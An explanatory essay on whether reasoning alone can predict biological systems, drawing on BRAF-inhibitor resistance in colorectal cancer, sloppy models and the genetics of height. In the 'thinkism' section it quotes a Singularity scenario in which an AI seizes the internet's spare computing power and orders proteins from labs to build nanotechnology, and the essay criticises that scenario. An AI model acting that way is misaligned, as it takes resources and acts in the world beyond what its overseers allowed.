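# Whether intelligence alone can reason through irreducibly complex systems such as biology

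## The question and its terms

Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree over how far reasoning can go towards predicting and controlling living things. Some hold that a sufficiently capable reasoner, human or machine, could do most of this by finding the few variables that matter. Others hold that organisms are too complex, too random or too poorly measured for reasoning to get far without slow experiments. Most recent participants have AI in mind, but the dispute is about knowledge and would make sense without computers. Predicting whether a given compound will shrink a given patient's tumour raises most of the issues in dispute.

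### One drug and two cancers

All living things consist of cells. A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell uses as instructions for making a protein. Proteins speed up the cell's chemistry, hold it in shape and pass signals, and many of them switch other proteins or genes on and off. These interactions form the cell's regulatory network. Signals in the network often loop back, so a change in one part can trigger an opposing change in another. Mutations, which are changes in the DNA, can cause a cell to keep dividing when it should stop, and its descendants can form a tumour.

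One signal for cells to divide passes along a chain of four proteins, RAS, RAF, MEK and ERK, each of which activates the next. *EGFR-mediated re-activation of MAPK signaling* (Corcoran, Ebi and colleagues, 2012) describes how mutations at one position in BRAF, a member of the RAF family, keep the chain permanently active. Such mutations occur in 50 to 60% of melanomas, a skin cancer, and 10 to 15% of colorectal cancers. The drug vemurafenib blocks the mutant protein, and in early melanoma trials roughly 60 to 80% of patients with the mutation responded. Laboratory tests on colorectal cancer cells also looked promising. In *Phase II Pilot Study of Vemurafenib* (Kopetz, Desai and colleagues, 2015), 21 colorectal cancer patients whose tumours had the mutation received the drug, and one had a confirmed response.

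Two laboratories published the main reason in 2012. Corcoran and colleagues found that the drug reduced ERK activity in colorectal cells, but that within 24 hours it had climbed back to between a quarter and a half of its starting level. EGFR, a receptor on the cell surface, was activating the chain from upstream, through RAS and a second RAF protein. Melanoma cells have little EGFR. *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR* (2012) also identified EGFR, through a genetic screen in which the researchers silenced signalling proteins and looked for those whose loss made the drug work better. When they put EGFR into melanoma cells, those cells became resistant as well.

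Could a far more capable reasoner have predicted this from what had been published by, say, 2010? Biologists already knew that ERK maintains the supply of Sprouty proteins, which can stop surface receptors from activating RAS. A careful reader might therefore have noticed that suppressing ERK would also remove a restraint on RAS. But that reader would have had several possible causes to consider. Corcoran and colleagues found four receptors highly active in the colorectal cells, and had to test drugs against each to learn that EGFR dominated. Earlier work on cell lines had pointed to a different pathway, PI3K, but its activation had no association with response in the patients Kopetz and colleagues treated.

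People in this dispute tend to conflate two kinds of reasoner. Intelligence alone means more or better thinking applied to data already collected, with no new experiments. A reasoner that can also order experiments is in a much stronger position. It could have ordered the test that singled out EGFR, which took some cells, four inhibitors and about a day.

### Prediction, explanation and control

Predicting means saying beforehand what will happen, explaining means identifying the parts and steps that cause it, and controlling means producing the outcome one wants. Success at one does not guarantee success at another. Doctors could predict that patients with metastatic BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer would do badly, with a median survival of about 12 months, but they could not work out from that prediction how to treat the disease.

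The explanation is still incomplete. According to *Unresponsiveness of colon cancer to BRAF(V600E) inhibition through feedback activation of EGFR*, blocking BRAF rapidly activates EGFR. Corcoran and colleagues looked for such a rise over 48 hours, saw none, and concluded that EGFR had already been active and that the drug let its signal through. Both accounts supported the same treatment, blocking BRAF and EGFR together. When Kopetz, Yoshino and colleagues (2025) added such a pair of drugs to chemotherapy in *Encorafenib, cetuximab and chemotherapy in BRAF-mutant colorectal cancer*, 60.9% of patients responded, against 40.0% on standard treatment. They wrote that they did not know which mechanisms produced the benefit. In later figures, reported in *Eastern Canadian Gastrointestinal Cancer Consensus Conference 2025*, median survival was 30.3 months against 15.1. Thirteen years of work thus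 produced a good deal of control with a partial explanation, though about a third of patients still do not respond.

Noah Smith, an economist who writes the blog Noahpinion, thinks this pattern could become common. He uses "cloud laws" to mean regularities too diffuse for a person to grasp or state but reliable enough for a machine to exploit. His example is language, which AI systems now handle fluently although nobody has reduced it to simple rules. Language is a favourable case because text is plentiful and anyone can check a sentence in seconds, while nobody can check a cancer treatment that quickly.

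### Four things "irreducibly complex" can mean

The phrase covers at least four claims, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others. (Michael Behe, a biochemist who argues against Darwinian evolution, uses "irreducible complexity" for a different idea: a system that fails if any part goes missing and so, in his view, could not have evolved step by step.)

People who call a system irreducibly complex often mean that too many variables matter. If a tumour's response depends on thousands of features that each contribute a little, no short list of measurements will predict it. Others hope to find mediators, a set of variables through which everything else affects the outcome, so that measuring anything more would not improve the prediction. The colorectal case offers some support for both views. Adding one protein, EGFR, was enough to make melanoma cells resistant. But in the 2015 trial,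 Kopetz and colleagues found no correlation between a tumour's EGFR level and its response, although the trial had very little power to detect one because only one patient responded.

A different claim is that the system is computationally irreducible, meaning that no shortcut can predict its behaviour faster than running it. Astronomers have a shortcut for eclipses, which they can calculate centuries ahead. If tumours have no such shortcut, then even a complete description of this patient's cancer would not provide the answer any sooner than watching the cancer develop or running an equally laborious simulation.

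The needed information may also be absent from the data. Kopetz and colleagues re-examined tumours from their trial with an assay able to detect mutant DNA at 0.15%, where the standard genotyping needed about 10%. Nine of 16 tumours contained rare mutations in KRAS or NRAS, two of the genes for RAS proteins, at a median frequency of 0.21%. They also implanted mice with a patient's tumour that had such mutations at under 0.1%. A close relative of vemurafenib shrank it at first, but resistance developed within eight weeks, and in the resistant tumours the KRAS mutation had reached more than 40%. A reasoner with only the standard laboratory report could not have known whether this tumour had those cells, though a better instrument could find them. The rare mutations are not a full explanation, since they did not track response in the patients. Chaos, the exponential growth of small differences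 in a system's starting state, makes the shortage of information worse, because no instrument measures perfectly.

The strongest claim is that no model is possible even in principle, because organisms keep changing which variables are relevant, and no description fixed in advance, however large, could cover what they will do. Tumours do evolve under treatment, but that alone doesn't establish the claim, because some of the changes can be anticipated. For example, researchers had already seen rare KRAS and NRAS mutations cause resistance to drugs against EGFR, so someone who knew the literature could have listed these mutations as possible causes of resistance.

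### Knowing the laws and rebuilding the world

In *More Is Different* (1972), the physicist Philip Anderson, then at Bell Telephone Laboratories, accepted what he called the reductionist hypothesis that everything, including minds and bodies, obeys the same simple laws. He denied that this implies a "constructionist" hypothesis that one could start from those laws and reconstruct everything else. His argument is the classic answer to the objection that, because cells obey physics and physicists know the relevant laws, a powerful enough mind could work upwards from them.

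Anderson's simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid with one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. The laws of quantum mechanics treat the pyramid and its inside-out version alike, and ammonia reflects this symmetry by flipping between the two about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide, a heavier molecule of the same shape, flips at a tenth of the rate. Phosphorus trifluoride, heavier still, flips too slowly to observe. A sugar molecule of about 40 atoms from a living organism never flips, so it keeps its handedness. The same laws govern all these molecules, but to describe the sugar a chemist has to set the laws' symmetry aside and work with a new fact, handedness, that nobody would think to derive from the equations. Anderson thought each level of science needs new concepts in this way, and that more levels separate DNA from human behaviour than separate DNA from quantum electrodynamics.

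This argument makes it look hopeless to compute a tumour's fate from the behaviour of its electrons. It leaves open learning rules at the level of cells, and Anderson himself thought that analysis, unlike synthesis, could be "fruitful in all kinds of ways". He also doubted that there was much of a useful parallel between the simple physical cases and the biological ones. His most quoted historical example is superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold materials. Physicists had every fundamental law they needed to explain it for 30 years before anyone did. They lacked an idea, and a better reasoner might have had it sooner. But they also had measurements of superconductors going back to 1911, without which they would hardly have known that there was anything to explain.

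### The charge of "thinkism"

The word "thinkism" comes from Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, who used it on his blog, The Technium, on 29 September 2008. His post, *Thinkism* (2008), attacks a forecast called the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the writer Vernor Vinge had predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would soon be created. He and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected such machines to design still better ones and quickly solve the remaining technical problems. Kelly quotes a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a group that promoted the idea, in which an AI absorbs the internet's spare computing power in hours and solves the folding of artificial proteins in a few more. It then emails orders to several laboratories and two days later receives proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. The expectation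 persists in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a web page on the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, which also ties much of such a system's power to its ability to advance science and technology.

Kelly's diagnosis was "a confusion between intelligence and work", and he gave two separate reasons for it. He argued that the facts that would explain how a cell ages are not in the published literature, so nobody could extract them by reading all of it and thinking hard. He also argued that experiments on living things take days, months or years because nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. In his view, even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly granted that AI would speed science up and would ask questions that no human would ask. In a later essay on The Technium, *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he added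 that a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and that a simulation of every molecule in a body would run slower than the body.

The last point is right about complete simulations, but a doctor wants to predict the size of a tumour in two months, not the state of every molecule, and what a simulation omits may or may not affect that prediction. Kelly's scenario is also not quite a case of intelligence alone, since laboratories make the proteins. The implausible part is that the first design works. On the claim that the literature does not contain the answer, The Technium gives no example in which people had already learned all they could from a body of biological data. The collider comparison is strongest where no relevant data exist, which is less clearly true of biology, given its huge published record.

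### Three theses

Suppose that a biological project needs *n* rounds of experiment, each of which has to wait for the one before, that a round takes time *e*, and that all the thinking together takes time *t*. The project then takes

*T* = *t* + *n* × *e*.

With two years of thinking and eight one-year rounds, the total is ten years. Infinitely fast thinking would remove two of them. Any further speedup depends on whether better thinking also reduces *n*, and most of the dispute is among three answers to that question.

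The boldest thesis is that a good enough reasoner needs only existing data, so *n* falls to zero or to a single final check. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, supports it with cases where people had what they needed but failed to put it together. Ancient civilisations, for example, could have made hot-air balloons, but nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. The paper also argues that a good mind needs little information, citing a study in which half the respondents recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels. This second example is weaker than it looks, because the respondents had seen Napoleon many times before and only had to pick him out from faces they already knew. A reasoner facing an unfamiliar mechanism in a cell has no such set of known answers to choose from.

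A more moderate thesis is that a better reasoner needs far fewer experiments. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would learn from a thousand, by choosing the most useful ones. It adds that robots can run many experiments at once, and describes one machine that tests 1,536 compounds in a single cycle. The ratio of ten to a thousand is illustrative rather than measured. Parallel testing helps only when experiments don't depend on each other's results, so it allows more experiments in each round without making the round shorter.

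The sceptical thesis is that returns to intelligence fall quickly because other inputs run short. The inputs usually cited are data, laboratory capacity and waiting time, which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, calls limiting factors. The sceptical thesis is compatible with the moderate one. If a reasoner cuts eight rounds of testing to two and each round is a five-year clinical trial, the answer is still ten years away.

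Noahpinion collects several different versions of the sceptical thesis. The AI researcher François Chollet conjectures that intelligence has an upper bound, just as a ball can only get so round, and this bound would hold even with unlimited data. The investor Clifford Sosin says the limit is contact with reality, because a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but produces no new facts. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of fast AI timelines, argue that many real-world tasks, such as forecasting elections, have a high irreducible error, and that trained people are already close to it. Irreducible error is the error that remains for the best possible predictor with the information available. Their argument may or may not carry over to cells, because the size of this error depends on the information as well as on the system. If a tumour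 has a few resistant cells, someone reading the standard genotyping report faces one irreducible error, and someone with an assay sixty times as sensitive may face a smaller one.

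## The argument that a few variables settle most outcomes

A cell contains tens of thousands of kinds of molecule, and a change to any of them might affect a tumour's response to a drug. Anyone who thinks a capable reasoner could predict that response has to explain why it need not measure them all. John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, offers a general answer in *Science in a High-Dimensional World* (2021), a post on the web forum LessWrong. He argues that many things can influence an outcome but only a few do so directly, and that a scientist who knows those few can ignore the rest.

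### The sled

Wentworth imagines early scientists who want to know what determines the speed of a sled on a slope. As far as they know, it could be the angle of the hill, the weight of the sled, the phase of the moon, foxes running through the woods, or any of billions of other things. They build a standard sled, load it with standard weights and send it down a smooth board at a fixed angle. After some trial and error, they find that the sled reaches the same speed every time if they hold about a dozen conditions constant.

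The scientists can stop worrying about the moon and the foxes, since both kept moving during those runs and the speed stayed the same. The result looks narrow because nobody goes sledding on a standardised board, and the scientists still don't know how fast a heavier sled would go on a steeper hill, but they do know which dozen things to look at.

Information theory makes the step from "repeatable" to "nothing else matters" precise. Call the outcome *Y*, the conditions the scientists hold fixed or measure *M*, and any other variable in the universe *X*. The conditional mutual information is

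*I*(*X*; *Y* | *M*) = *H*(*Y* | *M*) − *H*(*Y* | *M*, *X*).

*H* stands for uncertainty, in bits. In words, the information *X* adds about *Y* once you know *M* is the uncertainty about *Y* left after learning *M*, minus the uncertainty left after learning both *M* and *X*. If *M* predicts *Y* perfectly, no uncertainty is left after learning *M*, so *X* adds nothing, whatever *X* is. *M* is then a set of mediators. If *M* predicts *Y* almost perfectly, *X* can remove at most the little uncertainty that remains. For a yes-or-no outcome that *M* predicts correctly 99% of the time, that is about 0.08 bits, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

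Some outcomes are too random for a few variables to settle, so Wentworth considers averages instead of single events. Nobody can predict one roll of a die, but the proportions in several thousand rolls are predictable, so nothing else in the universe affects them much. This makes the argument less useful in medicine, where a trial can establish that about 60% of patients respond to a treatment, but each patient would still like to know whether she will respond.

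### A thousand causes and two mediators

Biologists sometimes say that everything in a cell affects everything else. Switching off one of an animal's genes or changing its diet measurably shifts the levels of most of its molecules. Wentworth accepts this but denies that it makes the outcome hard to predict.

A small invented example shows why. Suppose that a thousand causes can each be on or off, independently and with equal chance. Each of the first 500 raises the amount of protein A by one unit when it is on, and each of the other 500 does the same for protein B. The cell's growth rate is

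*Y* = 2A − B.

All thousand causes affect growth, *Y*. Turning on a cause behind A raises *Y* by 2, and turning on a cause behind B lowers it by 1. Across many cells, *Y* averages 250, with a standard deviation of 25. A researcher who measured the hundred most influential causes would explain 16% of the variance and reduce the typical error only from 25 to about 23, but one who measured just A and B could predict *Y* exactly. If A is 260 and B is 240, *Y* is 280, regardless of which 260 causes behind A are on. A long list of weak influences is therefore poor evidence that an outcome is unpredictable.

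Wentworth expects a few variables to settle most outcomes in real cells mainly because things interact directly only with what is near them, and only so much can be near at once. Most proteins in a cell never act on each other directly, so he describes the network of biochemical interactions as "connected, but extremely sparse". The variables that mediate an outcome are its immediate neighbours in that network. He adds that even long-range influences usually reduce to a few numbers. For example, one star's pull on another depends on its total mass and hardly at all on the details of its plasma.

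In his account, scientists do a lot of laboratory work to find mediators. He imagines a biologist whose yeast cultures are genetically identical and seem to have been treated identically, yet some flourish and others die. She checks the position of the dishes, the order of preparation, mutations, viruses and much else, and eventually finds that most of the randomness disappears if she starts every culture from cells that have already divided the same number of times. So his argument doesn't support the thesis that existing data are enough. It fits better with the view that a good reasoner would need fewer experiments because she would know what to look for.

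### Objections and replies

Even if the mediators exist, we may be unable to measure them. If no instrument can detect B in the example above, measuring A alone leaves a typical error of 11, and all 500 causes behind B again help predict *Y*. Imprecise measurement has a similar effect, and it does the most harm when the outcome depends on a threshold. Suppose the cell divides only if *Y* is above 250, and the test for A has a typical error of 5 units. The resulting estimate of *Y* correlates at 0.93 with the true value, which is high for biology, but it puts about one cell in eight on the wrong side of the threshold.

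Rare cases cause a related problem. If one tumour cell in a thousand carries a resistance mutation, the prediction that each cell will die is right 99.9% of the time, and the tumour grows back. The formula is still correct, since the remaining uncertainty is small when averaged over cells, but that uncertainty concerns the resistant cells, which determine the patient's outcome.

Wentworth notes that the scientists may hold something constant without realising it. If they never vary the air pressure, for example, they won't learn that it affects the sled. Repeating the experiment elsewhere often catches such mistakes. Where it doesn't, he replies, the condition is probably constant outside the laboratory too, and the predictions will keep working until somebody takes a sled into space. But medicine fairly often uses treatments outside the conditions in which they were tested. A researcher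 who had tested vemurafenib only in melanoma, where EGFR is always low, could easily have overlooked EGFR until the drug was used in colorectal cancer. Each cell type may need its own list of mediators, and researchers can't tell from a list's success in one type whether it will fail in another.

A commenter on the post objects that most new drugs fail in clinical trials, even though each was supposed to act on a mediator of the disease. The reply is that companies seldom aim at mediators. They pick something that correlates with the disease and may not even cause it. The example given is amyloid beta, a protein fragment that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease, and which was the target of a long series of unsuccessful drugs. (Antibodies that clear the plaques have since slowed the decline modestly in some large trials, so amyloid probably has some causal role,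 though nothing like that of a variable through which everything else acts.)

This reply is plausible, but it comes close to making the claim untestable. If every failed target is judged not to have been a mediator, no number of failures could count against the view that mediators exist. The reply also leaves open whether mediators are meant to predict an outcome or to control it. Yesterday's scan predicts the size of today's tumour very well, but editing the scan would not shrink the tumour. Conversely, as a reader's review of the post points out, most medical research tests whether one molecule improves one condition, which does not require a complete list of what the condition depends on.

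Another commenter notes that the sled scientists would still need something like Newton's laws to predict the speed at a new weight and angle. But once few variables remain, people can try the combinations and record the results, as chemists did with their tables of reaction rates. Trying every combination of three variables with ten settings each takes a thousand runs, while the sled's dozen variables would take a trillion. A dozen variables are manageable only if they act more or less separately, or if the outcome changes so smoothly that people can estimate the rest from a few measurements.

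I think the most serious gap concerns time.

Sparse connections guarantee a short list of causes only for the next step. If each molecule acts on ten others, its influence can reach a hundred molecules in two steps and ten thousand in four. The next links in the chain were enough to predict that vemurafenib would lower ERK activity, but not that the activity would recover through EGFR, which is further away in the network. Forecasting a tumour two months ahead therefore also requires the other part of Wentworth's argument, that distant influences reduce to a few numbers. He illustrates that part with stars but gives no example from cells.

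### Sloppy models

Better evidence comes from a group of physicists around James Sethna at Cornell University, who study sloppy models. These are models whose predictions depend strongly on a few combinations of their parameters and hardly at all on the rest. One of their standard examples is a sum of two decaying exponentials. To give it a medical reading, suppose that a drug is killing two populations of tumour cells, each of which starts at a billion. The number left after *t* weeks, in billions, is

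*y*(*t*) = e^(−θ₁*t*) + e^(−θ₂*t*),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two death rates. The doctor can count only the total. The table gives that total for three pairs of rates.

| Week | Rates 1.00 and 1.00 | Rates 0.80 and 1.25 | Rates 1.20 and 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.213 | 1.206 | 1.084 |
| 1 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.588 |
| 1.5 | 0.446 | 0.455 | 0.319 |
| 2 | 0.271 | 0.284 | 0.173 |
| 8 | 0.0007 | 0.0017 | 0.0001 |

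For the first two weeks, death rates of 1.00 and 1.00 give almost the same totals as rates of 0.80 and 1.25, because the slower deaths in one population nearly cancel the faster deaths in the other. Raising both rates by similar amounts, to 1.20 and 1.25, changes the totals about ten times as much. Physicists call the sum of the rates a stiff combination, meaning that the data determine it closely, and the difference between them a sloppy one. A doctor with counts from weeks 0.5, 1 and 2, accurate to about 0.02, could not tell whether the two populations die at the same rate. She could still predict the total at week 1.5, because equal and unequal rates give nearly the same answer.

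In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues looked for this pattern in 17 published models of cell division, daily rhythms, metabolism and signalling. Each model was a set of equations describing how the amounts of various molecules change over time. The models had from about ten to more than 200 parameters, such as the rate at which one protein activates another. The researchers calculated how much small changes in the parameters would alter the predicted time courses, then ranked the combinations of parameters by influence.

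All 17 models were sloppy, and in 16 of them the sensitivities spanned more than a factor of a million. Because the measure uses squared changes, the parameters in those models could move over a thousand times as far along the sloppiest combination as along the stiffest before the behaviour changed by the same amount. The sensitivities were spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, with no gap between the combinations that mattered and those that didn't. The number of variables that matter in such a model therefore depends on how precise a prediction one wants.

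One of the models, which Kevin Brown and colleagues had built earlier, describes how growth factors activate ERK in rat cells, through some of the same chain of proteins as in the vemurafenib story. Brown's group fitted the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments, which left every parameter uncertain by more than a factor of 50. Yet the model gave precise predictions of how the cells would respond to new interventions, including how active ERK would be after the researchers stimulated EGFR and blocked the PI3K pathway. Experiments confirmed some of these predictions.

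Gutenkunst and colleagues then asked how precisely a researcher would have to measure the parameters one at a time to make that prediction. She would have to measure all 24 to within about 25%, which would be hard to do in a living cell even for one. If she measured 23 that precisely but knew the rate at which one RAF protein activates MEK only to within a factor of a thousand, the prediction would be useless. The same was true for about 18 of the 24. So a modest set of whole-system measurements gave a better prediction than a nearly complete set of individual parameter measurements. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to reason from existing data, provided that the data describe the kind of behaviour they want to predict.

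Why is the pattern so common? Quinn, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Information geometry of multiparameter models*, review a proof that it follows from smoothness. A smooth curve cannot do much between the points where someone has measured it. Suppose that a model's predictions run over times from −*T* to *T*, with *T* less than 1, and that one can write each as a power series in time with no coefficient larger than 1. Cutting the series off after *N* terms then causes an error of at most

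*T*^*N* / (1 − *T*).

With *T* = 0.5, ten terms leave an error below 0.002. That holds whether the model has ten parameters or ten thousand, so most of the ten thousand can have only very little separate effect on the predictions. The proof covers models fit by least squares whose predictions vary smoothly with the experimental conditions. It applies less well when a small change in conditions flips a cell from one state to another.

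### From models to cells

In *Sloppiness and Emergent Theories in Physics, Biology, and Beyond* (2015), Transtrum, Machta and colleagues think that sloppiness explains why science is possible. Their physical example is diffusion. Particles that hop according to quite different microscopic rules spread out in the same way after enough steps, because only the average and the spread of the hops still matter. One can therefore predict how ink spreads in water by measuring a diffusion constant, without modeling the motion of individual water molecules. They suggest that biologists who try to measure every parameter in a cell are taking the opposite approach.

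Transtrum and a colleague reduced the rat-cell model from 48 parameters to 12 and from 29 equations to 6 by repeatedly pushing the least important combination of parameters to an extreme, such as zero or infinity, and removing it. The smaller model fitted the same data and made the same predictions. But one of its 12 parameters combines seven of the original ones, including several rates that involve BRAF and MEK. A few combinations can therefore determine an outcome while depending on many parts, just as A and B each depended on 500 causes. This matters for control because, as Transtrum and colleagues note, drugs act on specific proteins and mutations on individual genes.

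A sceptic can fairly object that all this is about models. If smoothness produces sloppiness almost everywhere, finding sloppiness in 17 models of cells is weak evidence about cells in particular. Transtrum and colleagues raise another worry: scientists may choose to study systems in which they can see patterns. A cellular circuit with hundreds of parameters that each controlled something different and important would be incomprehensible, and few people would try to model it. They add that such a circuit would probably have trouble evolving.

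Experiments on organisms provide the kind of direct support that Wentworth's argument lacked. *Soft Modes as a Predictive Framework for Low Dimensional Biological Systems* (2024) reviews large-scale experiments in which researchers disturbed biological systems with mutations or changes in the environment. The systems could have responded in an enormous number of ways but showed only a few stereotyped changes. *Simple biological controllers drive the evolution of soft modes* (2025) offers a possible reason. Organisms regulate themselves with fairly crude feedback, which responds to a few signals rather than the full state of the cell. Such feedback works best if most disturbances push the cell in the same few directions, so evolution should favour cells that behave that way. The theory implies that proteins which protect a cell from environmental stress should also protect it from mutations,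 and the paper tests this on data from about 5,000 yeast strains, each missing a gene. However, a few typical responses can account for most of what cells do and still miss a rare resistant cell.

Even good predictions may not reveal how the cell works. Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues (2026) point out in *Simulating is not always understanding* that if a model's behaviour hardly depends on most of its parameters, a good fit is hardly any evidence that the mechanisms behind those parameters are real. They compare two models of cell division in frog embryos. The detailed one has 13 free parameters. The simpler one has three and produces much the same cycle, because it replaces a group of interacting proteins with a single switch-like response curve. Experimenters measured that curve rather than deriving it by thinking about the 13 parameters.

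### New conditions

In the tumour example, the two explanations' predictions agree for the first two weeks but differ widely by week 8. If both populations die at a rate of 1.00, about 700,000 cells are left. If the rates are 0.80 and 1.25, 1.7 million are left, nearly all from the population that dies more slowly. The early counts did not determine that population's death rate, but the week 8 total depends almost entirely on it. *Think before you fit* (Preston, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that parameters the data barely constrain can undermine predictions outside the range of those data.

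Experiments designed to determine every parameter can make an approximate model's predictions worse. Joshua Apgar and colleagues searched over 160,000 possible experiments on the rat-cell network and found five that, according to the model, would together determine all 48 parameters to within 10%. In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) tested this plan in simulation. Their "real" cell was a slightly more detailed model with 70 parameters, which included a step in each enzyme reaction that the original had approximated. They chose the parameter values so that the approximation was accurate to within 10% for each reaction on its own. Then they simulated the five experiments and fitted the 48-parameter model to the results. If the model had been adequate, its total squared error would have been around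 7,000. It was never below 96,000, and the model lost all its predictive power. The omitted details had been harmless in the original 14 experiments but mattered in the new ones, which Apgar's group had chosen because they would expose parameter combinations that the old data left undetermined.

The same thing happened with real data. White and colleagues took a six-parameter model of how cells in the lining of the small intestine repair their DNA after radiation. It fitted 19 experiments reasonably well, with an estimated model error about three-quarters the size of the measurement noise. They then used the model to choose further experiments that would pin down its parameters. When they added these experiments, the model error rose to twice the noise. They don't know what the model is missing, but their best guess is that the cells repair their DNA at several rates, which a single rate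 could approximate within the original range of experiments.

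## How many variables living things turn out to need

The sled argument and the sloppy models give general reasons to expect that a few variables will often be enough. Biologists have also counted the variables in particular cases, and their counts range from four proteins, for a cell's position in a fly embryo, to more than 12,000 DNA variants, for human height. These counts do not all measure the same thing. The number of causes that affect an outcome can be far larger than the number of variables needed to predict it, as the thousand causes behind proteins A and B showed. How the causes combine also often determines how much data a reasoner needs.

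### Ten thousand effects and twenty switches

Suppose 10,000 gene variants affect a trait, each accounts for a ten-thousandth of the variance between people, and their effects add up. A researcher can estimate one variant's effect by comparing people who carry it with people who don't. The effects of the other 9,999 variants roughly cancel out, and the researcher can use the same people for all 10,000 comparisons. With a million people, each estimate would be off by about a tenth of the true effect, and the sum of the estimates would predict about 99% of the variance in new people.

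Suppose an outcome depends on only 20 switches, each on or off with equal chance, and occurs when an odd number of them are on. Mathematicians call this rule parity. Comparing people who have a given switch on with people who have it off reveals nothing, because half of each group has the outcome. Even someone who knows 19 of the switches can predict the outcome no better than a coin toss. The switches have 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible settings. A million people picked at random would cover about 61% of them, and a researcher who only tabulated the results would have no basis for predicting the rest.

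Better thinking could greatly reduce the data needed here. A reasoner who guessed the rule could confirm it with 30 people, since coin tosses would match all 30 outcomes only about once in a billion tries. Experiments would also help. Flipping any switch that matters always changes the outcome, so someone able to flip the switches would soon learn which ones those are, even though the comparisons don't reveal them.

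### Human height

Most inherited traits studied so far are much closer to the case of 10,000 small effects. Height is the best-studied example because it is easy to measure and runs strongly in families. Twin studies put its heritability, the share of the variance associated with genetic differences, at about 80%. The first large searches for the variants responsible covered more than 50,000 people and found 54 places in the genome that together explained about 5% of the variance, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. A larger study in 2010 raised this to 180 places and about 10%, according to *Forensic skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*. Geneticists called the shortfall "missing heritability", and some suspected that it lay in gene interactions, where the effect of one variant depends on which others are present. *Beyond Mendel* still treats the shortfall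 as a sobering problem for the classical approach.

Yengo and colleagues (2022), in *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, pooled data on 5.4 million people. They tested about 1.4 million positions in the genome and found 12,111 variants with separate effects on height. They also re-analysed earlier studies by the same method, so the counts for people of European ancestry are comparable across studies but differ a little from those first published.

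| Study | People | Variants found | Share of genome close to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 130,010 | 240 | 0.5% |
| 2014 | 241,724 | 633 | 1.4% |
| 2018 | 695,648 | 2,794 | 5.8% |
| 2022 | 4,080,687 | 9,863 | 18.4% |

The number of variants linked to height was still rising at four million people, but prediction had nearly stopped improving. Increasing the sample from 2.5 to 4 million Europeans added 2,843 variants and less than 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. About 250,000 people had already been enough to identify the broad groups of genes involved, so learning what kinds of process affect height takes much less data than predicting how tall somebody will be.

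A score that adds up the 12,111 effects predicts about 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry. For an individual, this reduces the typical error only modestly, from perhaps 6.5 centimetres to 5. The parents' average height predicts about as well, and combining it with a genetic score raises the figure to about 54%. In people of mainly African ancestry, the score predicts only about 10%, although the variants that affect height seem to be largely the same. Many variants in the score are only markers that people tend to inherit along with the real cause, and those associations differ between populations. Yengo and colleagues attribute up to 84% of the lost accuracy to this and to differences in how common the variants are.

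Some of the missing heritability lay in variants too rare for these studies to detect. *Whole-genome sequencing of 490,640 UK Biobank participants* describes the genomes of volunteers in a long-running British health study. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Yengo and colleagues, 2025) used 347,630 of those genomes to study 34 traits and diseases. On average, the variants accounted for about 88% of the heritability estimated from family relationships, with common variants contributing 68 percentage points and rare ones 20. For 15 of the traits, the estimates from variants and from family relationships did not differ significantly.

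This makes it less likely that interactions explain the missing heritability, but it does not rule interactions out. The family estimate counts only effects that add up, so interactions could come on top of it. The 88% is also an estimate of the total, not a prediction. Researchers can get it by measuring whether people who share more DNA are more alike, without knowing what any single variant does.

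### Why adding up works

*Genetic studies through the lens of gene networks* recounts that early geneticists disagreed over how separate, all-or-nothing hereditary factors could produce a smoothly varying trait like height. The additive model dates from 1918, when the statistician R. A. Fisher showed that many factors of small effect would produce such a trait if their effects added up.

Addition can predict traits even though genes interact all the time inside cells, partly because Fisher's additive effect is an average over all the other genes that people carry, and an average can absorb much of an interaction. Even parity looks additive if the switches are rarely on. Suppose that each of the 20 switches is on in 1% of people instead of half. Most people then have none on, some have one, and fewer than 2% have more than one. An additive formula now predicts about two-thirds of the variance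 under the same parity rule. The formula goes badly wrong only for the few people with several switches on. For example, someone with two on never has the outcome, but the formula gives her a probability of about 140%.

Small effects help too, because small changes to a smoothly varying system roughly add up. Sexual reproduction also helps, because it gives each child a random half of each parent's variants and breaks up most combinations. An additive score can therefore work well across a population and still be a poor guide to rare combinations, such as those that drugs and gene editing often create.

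### The omnigenic model

Boyle, Li and Pritchard (2017) proposed the omnigenic model in *An Expanded View of Complex Traits* to explain why the genetic variants that affect traits such as height are spread over most of the genome. Most stretches of 100,000 DNA letters seem to contribute to height, according to *A practical view of fine-mapping and gene prioritization*. In the omnigenic model, a limited number of core genes affect a trait directly, while nearly every other gene active in the relevant tissue affects the core genes slightly through the cell's regulatory network. These peripheral genes may outnumber the core genes by 100 to 1 or more, according to *Chargaff's second parity rule lies at the origin of additive genetic interactions*, so their tiny effects can add up to more than the core genes' own.

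Another explanation is that many diseases combine several processes, each with its own genes. Diabetes, for example, depends on blood fats, body fat and the cells that make insulin. *GWAS of three molecular traits highlights core genes and pathways*, from the group that proposed the omnigenic model, treats this as part of the explanation but gives reason to doubt that it is enough, because even the level of urate, a waste product in the blood, depends on a huge number of genetic variants.

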